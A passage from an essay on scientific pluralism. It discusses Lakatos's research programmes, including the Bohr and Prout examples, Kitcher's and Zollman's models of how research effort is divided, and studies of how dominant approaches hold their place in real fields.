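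Newton's law was challenged more than twice. In 1894, for example, the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed raising its exponent slightly above 2 to account for Mercury. But Gillies is right that none of these small amendments led anywhere, and they are good evidence against the idea that any rival is better than none. He also notes that physicists developed the kinetic theory to give a deeper explanation of thermodynamics, and he recommends looking for deeper explanations instead of contradictions. That is good advice, though a theory developed to give a deeper explanation may still turn out to contradict the accepted one. Gillies allows for this, since he wants scientists to propose such hypotheses occasionally and the community to tolerate some dissenters.

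### Tolerance, interaction and money

By this point neither side is defending a field in which everybody must work on one theory. Chang argues that his tolerant pluralism, which lets groups be single-minded as long as none suppresses the others, can combine the two positions. Kuhn's specialists need protection and autonomy for their detailed work, but not a monopoly. Since the groups need not argue with one another, they also avoid the endless disputes about foundations that Kuhn saw in the pre-paradigm period.

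Chang thinks Feyerabend would have had to accept such single-minded groups. In the early letters, Feyerabend could have objected that these groups reduce empirical content. By the 1970s he was defending the right of different traditions to live by their own standards, and he admired the Chinese government for restoring traditional medicine alongside Western medicine. Many traditions, including most scientific ones, believe that they alone are right, and he no longer had an easy argument for forbidding that belief.

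But tolerance alone would not have shown that the strict second law was false. If the students of heat and the believers in molecules had merely tolerated each other, neither group would have had much reason to ask what a jiggling grain meant for the other's theory. Chang therefore recommends a more demanding form, interactive pluralism, in which groups also compete, borrow from one another and sometimes combine their systems. He traces this to Feyerabend's remarks on nineteenth-century physics, though he thinks Feyerabend focused too much on hostile encounters.

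Interaction between rival systems requires more of scientists than tolerance does. They may believe that their own system is superior, but they must still think the others are worth their time. Kuhn's specialists do their detailed work partly by ignoring rival systems. A field could ask a minority to follow the work of several groups and leave the rest alone, which is roughly what Feyerabend's two components amount to.

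Chang says little about who would pay for the rivals. He remarks that a democracy knows how to divide resources among competing interests, "imperfectly yet reasonably", but this leaves open what a fair division would be. For example, the dominant group in Gillies's imaginary field never has to forbid anything. Its members only have to review grant applications and prefer the ones that make sense to them. Whether that counts as suppression depends on how much money the smaller groups ought to have had, which we cannot derive from the principle of tolerance.

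The philosopher Jamie Shaw took up the problem in *Feyerabend's Well-Ordered Science* (2021), which is about how an anarchist would distribute funds. He argues that Feyerabend's pluralism can guide the organisation of research once it includes an account of costs, which he takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In 1879 Peirce argued that researchers should divide their effort so that the last unit of effort spent on each problem brings the same gain. Researchers usually learn more from early work on a problem than from later work that costs the same. By this reasoning, a first small grant for a neglected theory may be worth more than the thousandth grant for the dominant one, even if the dominant theory is much more likely to be right.

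Shaw contrasts this with Philip Kitcher's ideal of a "well-ordered science", in which well-informed representatives of the public would deliberate about which research to pursue. Shaw objects that such planning assumes people can foresee where research will lead. The objection also applies to Chang's remark about democracy, since voters can't predict where an undeveloped theory will lead any better than scientists can.

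Peirce's rule makes proliferation more practical, but it favours rivals that produce results early. Almost fifty years passed between Clausius's work on the kinetic theory in the 1850s and Einstein's formula, which gave physicists the theory's first exact result about Brownian motion. The theory survived because it was useful for gases in the meantime. A rival with no such successes would look unpromising for decades, and a funder could not distinguish it from a theory that was never going to work. Holding an outlandish idea, as Feyerabend permits, is easy, but developing it until it can reveal a hidden refutation may take many people's careers.

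## How Lakatos compares rival research programmes

Lakatos tried to explain how to tell a slow but promising theory from a hopeless one. He thought people learn much more about a theory from how its defenders change it over the years than from a single success or failure. He gave a short version of this account, *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968), at a meeting of the Aristotelian Society in London. The full version is his long paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection.

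### The parts of a programme

Lakatos used the term "research programme" for a series of theories that share a hard core, the claims that members of the programme agree not to blame when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt surrounds the core, made up of auxiliary assumptions about such things as the number and masses of the planets and how the air bends their light. When a prediction fails, members change something in the belt. Lakatos called the rule against changing the core the negative heuristic.

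The positive heuristic is a rough plan for what to build next. Newton started with one point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like Sun. This violates his own third law, because the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both circle their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls (which required difficult mathematics), made the balls spin, and let the planets pull on one another. By Lakatos's account, Newton began to look anxiously at the observations only after these steps. He knew his early models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so refuting one would have taught him nothing.

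In Kuhn's account of ordinary research, scientists try to close gaps between prediction and measurement, and a gap that persists eventually troubles them. Lakatos thought that theorists instead take their problems from their programme's research plan and set most anomalies aside, hoping to turn them into successes later. In his view, they become very sensitive to anomalies only when the plan stops yielding new ideas, and in a field without a rival programme this feels like one of Kuhn's crises.

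Lakatos judged a programme by the changes its members make. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts a fact that earlier knowledge made improbable or even impossible. It is empirically progressive if observers then confirm some of what it predicts. A programme is progressive when its changes meet both conditions, though Lakatos required confirmation only now and then. It is degenerating when its changes predict nothing new, or when the new predictions keep failing.

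The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes two of Lakatos's examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it came back on time after Halley's death. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrially developed society. When it took place in Russia instead, they came up with an explanation. Lakatos objected that the Marxists had only been catching up with events, not that they had explained a failure, since Newton's followers did that too.

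A theorist could meet the definition simply by adding an unrelated claim to a failed theory, such as a correct weather forecast. Lakatos therefore also required that changes in a mature science come from the programme's own plan, and he thought that much of the social psychology of his day failed this test.

### Bohr's atom and the helium lines

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is Lakatos's most detailed example of a research programme. Ernest Rutherford had concluded that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus with electrons around it. According to Maxwell's theory, a circling electron constantly gives off light, so it should lose energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once. Bohr assumed that an electron can stay in certain orbits without giving off light, and that it emits light only when it jumps from one orbit to another. He knew that this contradicted Maxwell's theory, but Lakatos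 thought Bohr was right to go ahead as long as he treated the contradiction as a problem to solve later.

Bohr allowed only those orbits in which the electron's angular momentum is a whole multiple of Planck's constant divided by 2π. For an atom with a single electron, the wavelength λ of the light is then given by

1/λ = Z²R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here Z is the charge of the nucleus (1 for hydrogen), n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers that label the inner and outer orbits, and R is a constant that Bohr could calculate from the electron's mass and charge, Planck's constant and the speed of light. If n₁ is 2, the equation becomes the formula that the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer had found by trial and error in 1885. Other values of n₁ gave lines that nobody had seen, and physicists found three such series in 1914, 1922 and 1924.

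One set of known lines did not fit Bohr's model of hydrogen. In 1896 Edward Pickering had found a series in the light of the star Zeta Puppis that obeyed Balmer's formula only if n₂ could lie halfway between whole numbers, which the model forbids. Alfred Fowler later produced such lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. They crowd towards the same limit as Balmer's lines, so he attributed them to hydrogen. They did not appear in a tube of pure hydrogen, but Fowler had a plausible argument that helium could not be the source.

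Bohr replied that the source was helium that had lost one of its two electrons. The remaining electron circles a nucleus with Z = 2, so Z² is 4. If n₁ is 4, the formula becomes

1/λ = 4R(1/4² − 1/n₂²) = R(1/2² − 1/(n₂/2)²)

When n₂ is odd, n₂/2 lies halfway between two whole numbers, as Pickering's lines required. Bohr predicted that Fowler's lines would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen, and within the year E. J. Evans found one of them without hydrogen. This line, at 468.6 nanometres, belongs to a neighbouring series of ionised helium, in which n₁ is 3 instead of 4.

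Fowler accepted that the lines came from helium, but pointed out that Bohr's numbers were still wrong. Bohr's formula predicted that the constant for ionised helium would be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen, but the measured ratio was about 4.0016. The difference is 0.04 per cent, but it shifts Evans's line by about 0.19 nanometres, far more than the error a good spectroscopist would make.

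Bohr answered that he had simplified the calculation by holding the nucleus still. In fact the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of gravity, as a planet and the Sun do. For a nucleus of mass M and an electron of mass m, this changes the constant from R to

R/(1 + m/M)

A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times. The lighter nucleus moves more, so the correction lowers hydrogen's constant more than helium's, and the ratio rises:

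4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163

Lakatos counted this as progress because Bohr could not choose the answer. The correction is the standard one for two bodies that attract each other, and physicists already knew the masses. Lakatos thought Bohr would have made the same change without Fowler's objection, since Newton's programme had taken the same step. The correction also led to a new prediction, that the "constant" should differ slightly from one kind of atom to another. Harold Urey and his colleagues later used this to discover heavy hydrogen, whose nucleus has about twice the usual mass. They looked for faint lines shifted from the ordinary ones by the predicted amount, and found them in 1931.

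The same programme later included a rescue. Bohr's theory of the light from two-atom molecules gave a formula containing m², where m is a whole number, and the formula did not fit the data. Physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1) only because it did fit. Bohr would have been doing the same thing if he had simply multiplied helium's constant by 1.0004.

Fowler had already reported the helium discrepancy when Bohr calculated the ratio of 4.00163, so the ratio is not a new fact if a new fact must be one that nobody knew. In 1973 Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed that a fact should count as new if the theorist did not use it in constructing the theory. This seems the better rule, because it lets us credit Bohr with the ratio and Einstein with Mercury's perihelion, which astronomers had known about for half a century. But applying it requires knowing how a theory was constructed, and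 the published papers may not show that.

### Prout and the weight of chlorine

Lakatos's other long example is a research programme that progressed much more slowly. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms, so every element's atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Many measured weights did not fit, most famously chlorine's, at about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, so they had to attack the methods chemists used to purify elements, and Lakatos credits them with overthrowing one method after another. Some of them lost patience, including Jean Stas, who declared in 1860, after very careful measurements, that the theory was "without foundations". Jean Charles Marignac replied that Stas's experiments were excellent but that the methods might still contain a flaw.

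Stas's figure counted against Prout only on the auxiliary assumption that a gas which has been through every known chemical purification is a single element. In such cases, Lakatos advised scientists to try replacing the theory, then the assumption, then both, and to keep whichever combination leads to the most confirmed new predictions.

In this case the assumption was wrong. After 1910 Rutherford's colleague Frederick Soddy and others concluded that atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave alike in chemical reactions. Chlorine has about three atoms with a weight close to 35 for every one close to 37, which gives an average of about 35.5. Soddy compared the nineteenth-century measurements of atomic weight to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty.

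Lakatos was too generous in concluding that chemists had never had a rational reason to give up Prout's programme. Prout's central claim was not quite right, since most nuclei contain neutrons as well as hydrogen nuclei. A helium atom also weighs about 0.7 per cent less than four hydrogen atoms, because some of the mass is lost as energy when the parts combine. Lakatos admitted that he had tidied up the history. Prout had denied that there were any anomalies, rather than fighting against them, and had given chlorine's weight as exactly 36. The solution also came from outside the programme. In 1886 William Crookes guessed that some atomic weights were averages, but the theories he built on this idea failed. Soddy's idea came from the study of radioactivity, which Prout's followers had no reason to pursue.

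The programme still kept open a question that most chemists would have closed. If everybody had accepted Stas's verdict, the near-whole numbers would have looked like a coincidence. The case is therefore good evidence for letting a few people persist with a troubled idea, but weaker evidence that their persistence solves the problem.

### Early competition and late verdicts

Feyerabend had argued that some refutations need a rival theory. Lakatos extended this to all refutations by redefining falsification. On his account, scientists have falsified a theory only when they have another that explains everything the old one successfully explained and predicts new facts, some of which have been confirmed. Scientists who wait for a refutation before looking for rivals will therefore never get one. Lakatos described normal science as a research programme that has won a monopoly. He thought such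 monopolies had been rare and short, and wrote that "the sooner competition starts, the better for progress".

Part of this conclusion follows from the definition. Scientists can have good reason to distrust a theory before they have a replacement, and it helps to know that the theory is unreliable even if they must keep using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Lakatos always wanted people to stay with a degenerating programme until they had a better one, since he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without a successor. But his account supports starting new programmes early, since a young programme may take decades to produce its first confirmed predictions.

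Lakatos also argued that people can recognise an experiment as decisive between two programmes only in hindsight. An experiment can quickly decide between two versions of one programme, as the helium lines decided between a fixed nucleus and a moving one. Lakatos's main example of a contest between programmes is Albert Michelson's search for the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. In 1881 Michelson found no sign of the Earth's motion through it, and concluded that he had refuted Augustin Fresnel's theory of an ether at rest and confirmed George Stokes's theory that the Earth drags the ether along. Hendrik Lorentz showed that Michelson had expected an effect twice as large as Fresnel's theory implied. Michelson and Edward Morley repeated the experiment more precisely in 1887 and again found nothing.

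Lorentz then saved the resting ether by supposing that bodies shrink slightly as they move through it. In 1897 Michelson looked for the change in the ether's motion with height that Stokes's theory led him to expect. When he found none, he sided with Fresnel. Most physicists came to see the 1887 experiment as the great refutation of the ether only after Einstein's theory of relativity had explained the result and predicted much else. When Michelson received the Nobel Prize in 1907, neither the presentation speeches nor his own lecture mentioned the 1887 experiment.

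The history is persuasive, but a standard that works in hindsight gives little help to a physicist choosing what to work on in 1890. Lakatos advised such a physicist to be tolerant, and he agreed with Kuhn that a programme needs protection. Kuhn's normal science mainly protects a field's established theory, whereas Lakatos also wanted to protect young programmes, such as the early kinetic theory, from that theory. His test was whether a young programme would count as progressive if its powerful rival did not exist. He also wanted some people to stay with the old programme, so that the new one would have to account for everything the old one could.

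According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought Lakatos's account confirmed Kuhn's own view in different words. Lakatos disagreed because he thought Kuhn had no standard for saying when a field was right to change its mind. He complained that Kuhn's account made a revolution a matter of mob psychology. In Lakatos's account, a whole profession can be wrong about which programme is ahead, because a programme's record of predictions does not depend on how many people support it.

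### The time limit

Feyerabend had welcomed Lakatos's idea that rivals and stubbornness belong together, but he thought Lakatos's standards had no force. In Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, he pointed out that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, so a scientist who stays with it breaks no rule. Lakatos could set a time limit, but then his own complaint against hasty refutation would apply to it. Feyerabend asked, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, the standard forbids nothing, and he called it a "verbal ornament".

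Lakatos's cases support this. Prout's followers waited nearly a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a more awkward example. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme attributing group differences in intelligence test scores to environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores had risen too much from one generation to the next for heredity to be the cause. This was a striking success for the programme Urbach had judged weaker, though it does not settle what causes every other difference in scores.

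In his 1971 paper "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", Lakatos agreed that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, but may not deny its poor record. Taking a risk can be rational as long as one is honest with oneself about it. Both sides should therefore keep an honest public record of their successes and failures. Lakatos added that those who stay with a degenerating programme will mostly have to do so in private. He thought journal editors should refuse papers that only restate the position or explain evidence away with verbal adjustments, and research foundations should refuse to pay for the work.

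Feyerabend objected in *Against Method* that if Lakatos's standards do not make it irrational to continue a degenerating programme, they give editors and foundations no reason to stop anybody, so the pressure to abandon it would come from institutions and not from arguments.

The scorekeeping withstands this objection because it forbids claiming successes that a programme has not had, which matters in a field where every group announces progress. The rule for editors is also defensible, because they can apply it to each paper separately. They would accept a paper that makes a new prediction even if it came from a degenerating programme, and reject an empty paper from a successful one.

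The rule about money is much harder to defend. Researchers usually need money before they can find a new fact, so a foundation that waits for the fact may prevent its discovery. A foundation that refuses money has to assume that a programme's past record is a good guide to its future. That is probably true on average, but there are serious exceptions. Bohr's programme had one of the best records in physics in 1922, and by 1925 it was producing little except ad hoc fixes. Louis de Broglie's 1924 paper began the rival programme that replaced it, and Lakatos wondered what would have happened if de Broglie had published it ten years earlier. A foundation that looked only at past records in 1914 would have had no reason to fund him.

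A programme's poor record is a better reason to reduce its funding than to end it. Much also depends on what else the money could fund. A nineteenth-century chemist who still believed Prout's hypothesis needed little more than a laboratory, so stopping him would have saved almost nothing. The case for refusing funds is stronger when a failing programme uses equipment or people that its rivals need.

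## How many researchers should work on a rival

A foundation that agrees to fund a weaker programme still has to decide how many researchers to support. In "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977), Kuhn explained why a field may divide its effort without anybody planning it. He listed five values that scientists share when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These values can favour different theories. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, and it conflicted with the accepted physics of motion. Its general plan was simpler, but it was no easier to calculate with. Two astronomers who accepted all five values could therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

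Kuhn thought it was good for a field when its scientists chose differently between rival theories. Philosophers had looked for a rule that would settle such choices, but with a rule "all conforming scientists would make the same decision at the same time", which would remove the spread of risk he had already welcomed in 1969. He never said how widely the risk should be spread, and nothing in his account ensures that the number of dissenters matches the number a field needs.

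### Kitcher's division of labour

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, credited Kuhn's essay with raising the problem and gave it a mathematical form. He imagined that at noon on 23 April 1787 an experiment by Lavoisier raised the probability of the oxygen theory from 0.49 to 0.51. If every chemist had worked on the more probable theory, they would all have switched from phlogiston to oxygen at noon. Anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted chemists working on both theories throughout.

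In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, n people working on an approach solve the problem with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance that the approach can succeed at all, and k measures how quickly the probability approaches p as people are added. Each new person raises the probability by less than the one before. He also assumed that the two approaches cannot both succeed.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches. The favourite is right with probability 0.7 and the rival with probability 0.3, and k is 1/20. Twenty people on the right approach then have a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem, and sixty have a 95 per cent chance. If n people work on the favourite, the field succeeds with probability

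0.7(1 − e^(−n/20)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−(100−n)/20))

This is highest when moving one more person makes no difference, which is Peirce's rule about the last unit of effort:

0.7e^(−n/20) = 0.3e^(−(100−n)/20)

Taking logarithms gives n = 50 + 10 ln(0.7/0.3), or about 58.

| On the favourite | On the rival | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 70% |
| 90 | 10 | 81% |
| 80 | 20 | 88% |
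| 70 | 30 | 91% |
| 58 | 42 | 92% |
| 50 | 50 | 92% |

The first ten people on the rival add eleven percentage points, and the last twelve needed to reach the best split add about one. A field can therefore do well without precise probabilities, which nobody has. Dividing the profession among theories in proportion to their probabilities, which Kuhn called absurd, does almost as well here as the best split.

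The size of the field matters more. With the same numbers, a field of sixteen people or fewer should put everybody on the favourite, because the favourite still has easy gains left. A field of 1,000 could put only 100 people on the rival and succeed 99.8 per cent of the time. Similarly, in *Daring few, patient many*, a model of foraging groups, explorers tend to bring back the same information, so the best number of explorers grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

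In the model, it is worth putting some researchers on the rival because each researcher added to an approach contributes less than the one before. That assumption favours Feyerabend. The model also assumes that work on one approach reveals nothing about the other, which favours Kuhn. The 42 people on the rival therefore help only if the favourite is wrong. But in the case of Brownian motion, believers in molecules found evidence against the strict second law of thermodynamics. The model undervalues a rival that can produce evidence against the favourite.

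Kitcher dealt with part of this when he turned from methods to theories. If everybody works on one theory, the field gains a good deal (u₁) if the theory is true and loses as much if it is false. If the field gives both theories a fair chance, one may overcome its anomalies while the other does not, and settling the dispute in this way is worth a smaller amount (u₂). Let p now be the chance that a true theory overcomes its anomalies when enough people work on it. With probabilities q₁ and q₂ for the two theories, dividing the field is better when

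p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If q₁ is 0.7, q₂ is 0.3 and p is 0.9, the field should divide as long as u₂ is more than about 44 per cent of u₁. But Kitcher had to assume that a theory that overcomes all its anomalies is true, which he called very optimistic. In 1900 most physicists saw no serious anomaly in the strict second law of thermodynamics, even though it was false.

### When an approach needs many people

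Now suppose the example is the same except that an approach can succeed only if at least 60 people work on it, perhaps because it depends on a large instrument. A split of 58 to 42 never succeeds, because neither group is big enough. With 60 on the favourite and 40 on the rival, the field succeeds about 67 per cent of the time, and the 40 contribute nothing. The best policy is to put all 100 on the favourite, which succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

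Kuhn needs to assume that a paradigm achieves little until enough people work on it. A handful of people can't do much of the detailed work he expected of specialists. But the threshold has to be sharp and more than half the size of the field. Kitcher also considered a gentler curve, on which the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If it levels off at 60 people, the best split in the example is 55 to 45, and the field succeeds about 94 per cent of the time. History suggests that thresholds differ a great deal. Einstein looked for a consistent theory of the quantum almost alone, but an experiment in particle physics may need hundreds of people before it produces anything.

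Kitcher then asked whether a field could reach a good split without a planner. Kuhn had relied on scientists judging differently, but Kitcher showed that scientists who agree about everything may still divide if they want credit. Suppose the members of whichever group succeeds share a prize equally. Once the favourite becomes crowded, an ambitious researcher does better to join the rival. In the example with 100 people and no threshold, they settle at 77 to 23 and succeed about 89 per cent of the time, nineteen points better than if everyone chose the likelier approach.

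Ambition no longer divides researchers between approaches when an approach needs many people. If each approach's chance of success follows the gentler curve and levels off at 40 people, a researcher who leaves the favourite by himself cuts his chance of the prize from 0.7 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. So nobody moves, although the field would do far better with both approaches. Researchers would gain by switching only if at least eighteen moved together. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors who can take their students with them would help, and concluded that a little local autocracy may make a field more flexible.

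The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon thought such results were fragile. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, small changes to two key assumptions overturn them. Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know what everybody else is working on and how likely each approach is to succeed. Real researchers have to find these things out, and what they find depends partly on what they choose to work on.

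### Zollman's networks and the ulcer bacterium

In a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and extended in 2010, doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often, in 501 cases out of 1,000. In each round, every doctor gives a batch of 1,000 patients the treatment he thinks is better. He then uses the rules of probability to update his opinion from his own results and those of the colleagues he is in touch with. The difference between the treatments is so small that the new one succeeds fewer than 500 times in nearly half of the batches that receive it. If a few unlucky batches convince every doctor that the old treatment is better, they all stop using the new one, and no more evidence about it arrives.

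Zollman compared ways of connecting the doctors. When all of them saw all the results, they agreed quickly but were more likely to agree on the worse treatment. When each saw only the results of two neighbours, misleading results reached fewer doctors, and some kept using the new treatment long enough to show that it was better. Stubborn doctors who saw all the results also did very well, but stubborn doctors who saw few results often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs diversity that lasts for a while and then ends.

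In this model the evidence for a theory comes only from people who work with it, as Feyerabend said when he attacked the autonomy principle. The 2007 version also favours him by assuming that doctors already know exactly how good the old treatment is, so working with it never exposes a fault in it. Kuhn thought exposing such faults was what normal science did best. But he would have liked the outcome more than Feyerabend would, because the field settles on one option and is right to do so.

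Zollman's historical example was peptic ulcer disease. Doctors first proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause these ulcers, and at about the same time others blamed excess acid. Both ideas had followers until the middle of the twentieth century. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and he attributed earlier sightings to contamination. His stain shows the bacterium poorly. A silver stain would have shown it, but people used that mainly for nerve tissue. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him.

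Robin Warren, an Australian pathologist, saw the bacteria in 1979 after using a silver stain. He and Barry Marshall reported them in 1984, but the profession was sceptical. Marshall drank a culture of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005. On Zollman's reading, it was sensible for each doctor to believe Palmer, but the profession would have done better if fewer doctors had read him or more had been stubborn.

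The dates are a problem for that reading. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann used computers to search the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's article, and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before he published. They argued that the case therefore does not show the harm of spreading results too widely, and that other examples may be hard to find. The case still shows that having almost nobody work on a rival can do harm, because Palmer's result depended on an auxiliary assumption about his stain, and for some twenty-five years few people had any reason to test it.

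The effect in the model also holds under fewer conditions than it first appeared to. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of numbers. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of the sparse network fell below 2 per cent when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The sparse network was also only slightly more accurate in larger communities. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse group chose correctly in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12 per cent, but the sparse group took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

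Sparse communication helps only when the theories are hard to tell apart, the community is small and each batch of data is small. Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out that ignoring good data seems least sensible in these situations. They preferred to have some researchers keep testing the option that looks weaker, or to require more data before a field drops a theory. The first remedy is close to Feyerabend's principle of tenacity. The second delays the decision, which Kuhn would also have accepted.

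Some evidence suggests that real groups behave like Zollman's doctors. Brackbill and Centola (2020) gave groups difficult problems to solve and varied how efficiently their networks passed on information. In every trial, groups with inefficient networks had better average solutions and better best solutions than groups with efficient ones. The models also show a benefit for hard problems like these, but the experiment provides little evidence about easier ones.

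Later work has mostly examined the drawbacks of keeping opinions diverse. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five influences on whether a community settles too early: the density of its network, its size, the strength of its members' prior beliefs, their methods of learning, and weak ties between groups. Reducing communication was only one way to improve accuracy, and the improvements often required a lot of resources. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that the same mechanisms can delay agreement on a theory that is already successful. Researchers who still doubted today that a bacterium can cause ulcers, for example, would be wasting their effort.

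### Searching a landscape

Treatments in Zollman's model are either better or worse, but research approaches can also be similar or dissimilar to one another. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) represents this with a landscape where each point is a way of studying a topic and its height is how much a scientist would learn from it. The scientists start in different places and cannot see the hills until they reach them. Some ignore what others have done, followers prefer approaches that others have already tried, and mavericks avoid those approaches.

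Groups of followers did worse than scientists who worked independently, while groups of mavericks did far better than either. A few mavericks also made followers more productive in mixed groups. These results fit Feyerabend's view very well. But one of the measures of progress was how many of the valuable approaches the community had explored, and the mavericks' rule against repeating other people's work is almost bound to do well on that measure. The model also gives no credit for repeating an experiment more precisely, so it would have counted attempts to improve on Cavendish's measurement of the gravitational constant as no progress.

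Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors behind some of Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions. They showed that deliberately seeking novelty is not always the best strategy, and argued that Weisberg and Muldoon had given no epistemic reason for dividing the labour. They also extended the model to more complicated landscapes, where the value of an approach is a poor guide to the value of similar ones, and doubted that scientists there gain much by learning from one another. This doubt gives little support to Kuhn or Feyerabend, because Kuhn's specialists depend on one another's results and Feyerabend's rivals are supposed to learn from comparison.

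Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the success of the all-maverick group to implausible modelling choices. In her own landscape model, a mix of explorers, who open up new areas, and followers, who work them out, does better than a group of either kind alone, provided that scientists can change their approach fairly easily and know something of work unlike their own. This mix resembles Feyerabend's mixture of puzzle-solvers and critics. The result also shows a possible drawback of strict training, since Kuhn's specialists know little about work outside their own speciality. In the landscape model in *Better than Best*, researchers copy any approach that improves on their own instead of the best one they can see. The community then continues to pursue more approaches, including some that look poor at first and turn out to be valuable.

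### Rivals that nobody has built yet

In most of these models, the rival already exists and researchers only have to choose it. The Belgian philosopher Rogier De Langhe pointed out that new theories have to come from the same people who would otherwise be developing the old ones. In a model he published in 2014, each researcher weighs the gains from specialising in an existing theory against those from trying to make a new one. The field then alternates regularly between periods of work on established theories and periods when new ones spread.

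De Langhe's cycle looks like Kuhn's history of science, and it arises from individual choices without anyone planning it. It depends partly on the assumption that a theory, like a language, is more useful to each person when many others use it too. This assumption is natural for Kuhn but unwelcome to Feyerabend. The cycle may still not be the best one for the field, because researchers who gain by joining the majority may stay there too long, as Kitcher's prize-seekers do when a rival needs many people.

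The number of researchers working on rivals depends partly on whether those who explore can keep their jobs. *Science Utopia?* (2026) reports ten-year simulations in which large language models play researchers who deal with simulated journals and funders. Worlds with many explorers began with a wider spread of topics than the others, but more of their researchers dropped out and they ended with less diversity. Worlds with many cautious explorers kept their diversity for longer. These results depend on the simulation's rules for funding and publication, and evidence about real careers is a better guide to whether explorers stay in research. The results still count against the idea that a funder can get more rivals simply by encouraging more people to be bold.

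A rival group may also need some of Kuhn's discipline. *Challenging the Consensus* (2025) models a minority that already has a better solution than the majority. The minority found it much harder to spread its solution when it was small and when people tended to conform, and initial agreement among its members was vital. This supports Chang's view that single-minded groups can serve a pluralist field.

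*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models Feyerabend's claim that people see a theory's failures by comparing it with another theory. Its pluralist agents have a separate set of predictions and degree of confidence for each of two theories, phlogiston and oxygen. Its monist agents have only one set of estimates, which they adjust as evidence arrives. In one experiment, pluralist agents see burning bodies lose weight for eighty rounds and then gain weight. The agents become uncertain for a while and then switch to the oxygen theory, a little like a field in crisis.

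In another experiment, four agents saw all the evidence clearly and twenty saw only faint signs of the gain in weight. When the agents told one another which theory they favoured, the twenty came to accept the oxygen theory. When they shared only their predictions under each theory, the twenty still had not accepted it after several hundred rounds, and were slower than agents who did not communicate at all. The predictions were little help to agents who couldn't tell which theory to believe.

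The comparison is rather unfair to Kuhn. The monists appear in only one of the main experiments, and they begin with a blend of the two theories, whereas a chemist trained in phlogiston theory would have had definite expectations that a weighing could contradict. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not establish that pluralism improves discovery. Their agents cannot invent theories or choose experiments, and they receive the same observations whichever theory they favour. A rival theory in this model can therefore help explain evidence that everyone already has, but it cannot lead anyone to look for new evidence in the way that the kinetic theory led Perrin to measure the movements of his grains.

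## What studies of real fields show about dominant approaches

In Kitcher's model, an ambitious researcher leaves a crowded approach for a neglected one as soon as the move benefits them. Real researchers may face obstacles to switching, and social scientists have looked for these in databases of millions of papers, which show who publishes on a topic and whom they cite. Citations measure attention rather than truth, so they can show that a field concentrates on a few ideas, but not whether it does so because those ideas are good.

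### After a leading scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea on biomedical research. From a list of 12,935 eminent life scientists, the researchers identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

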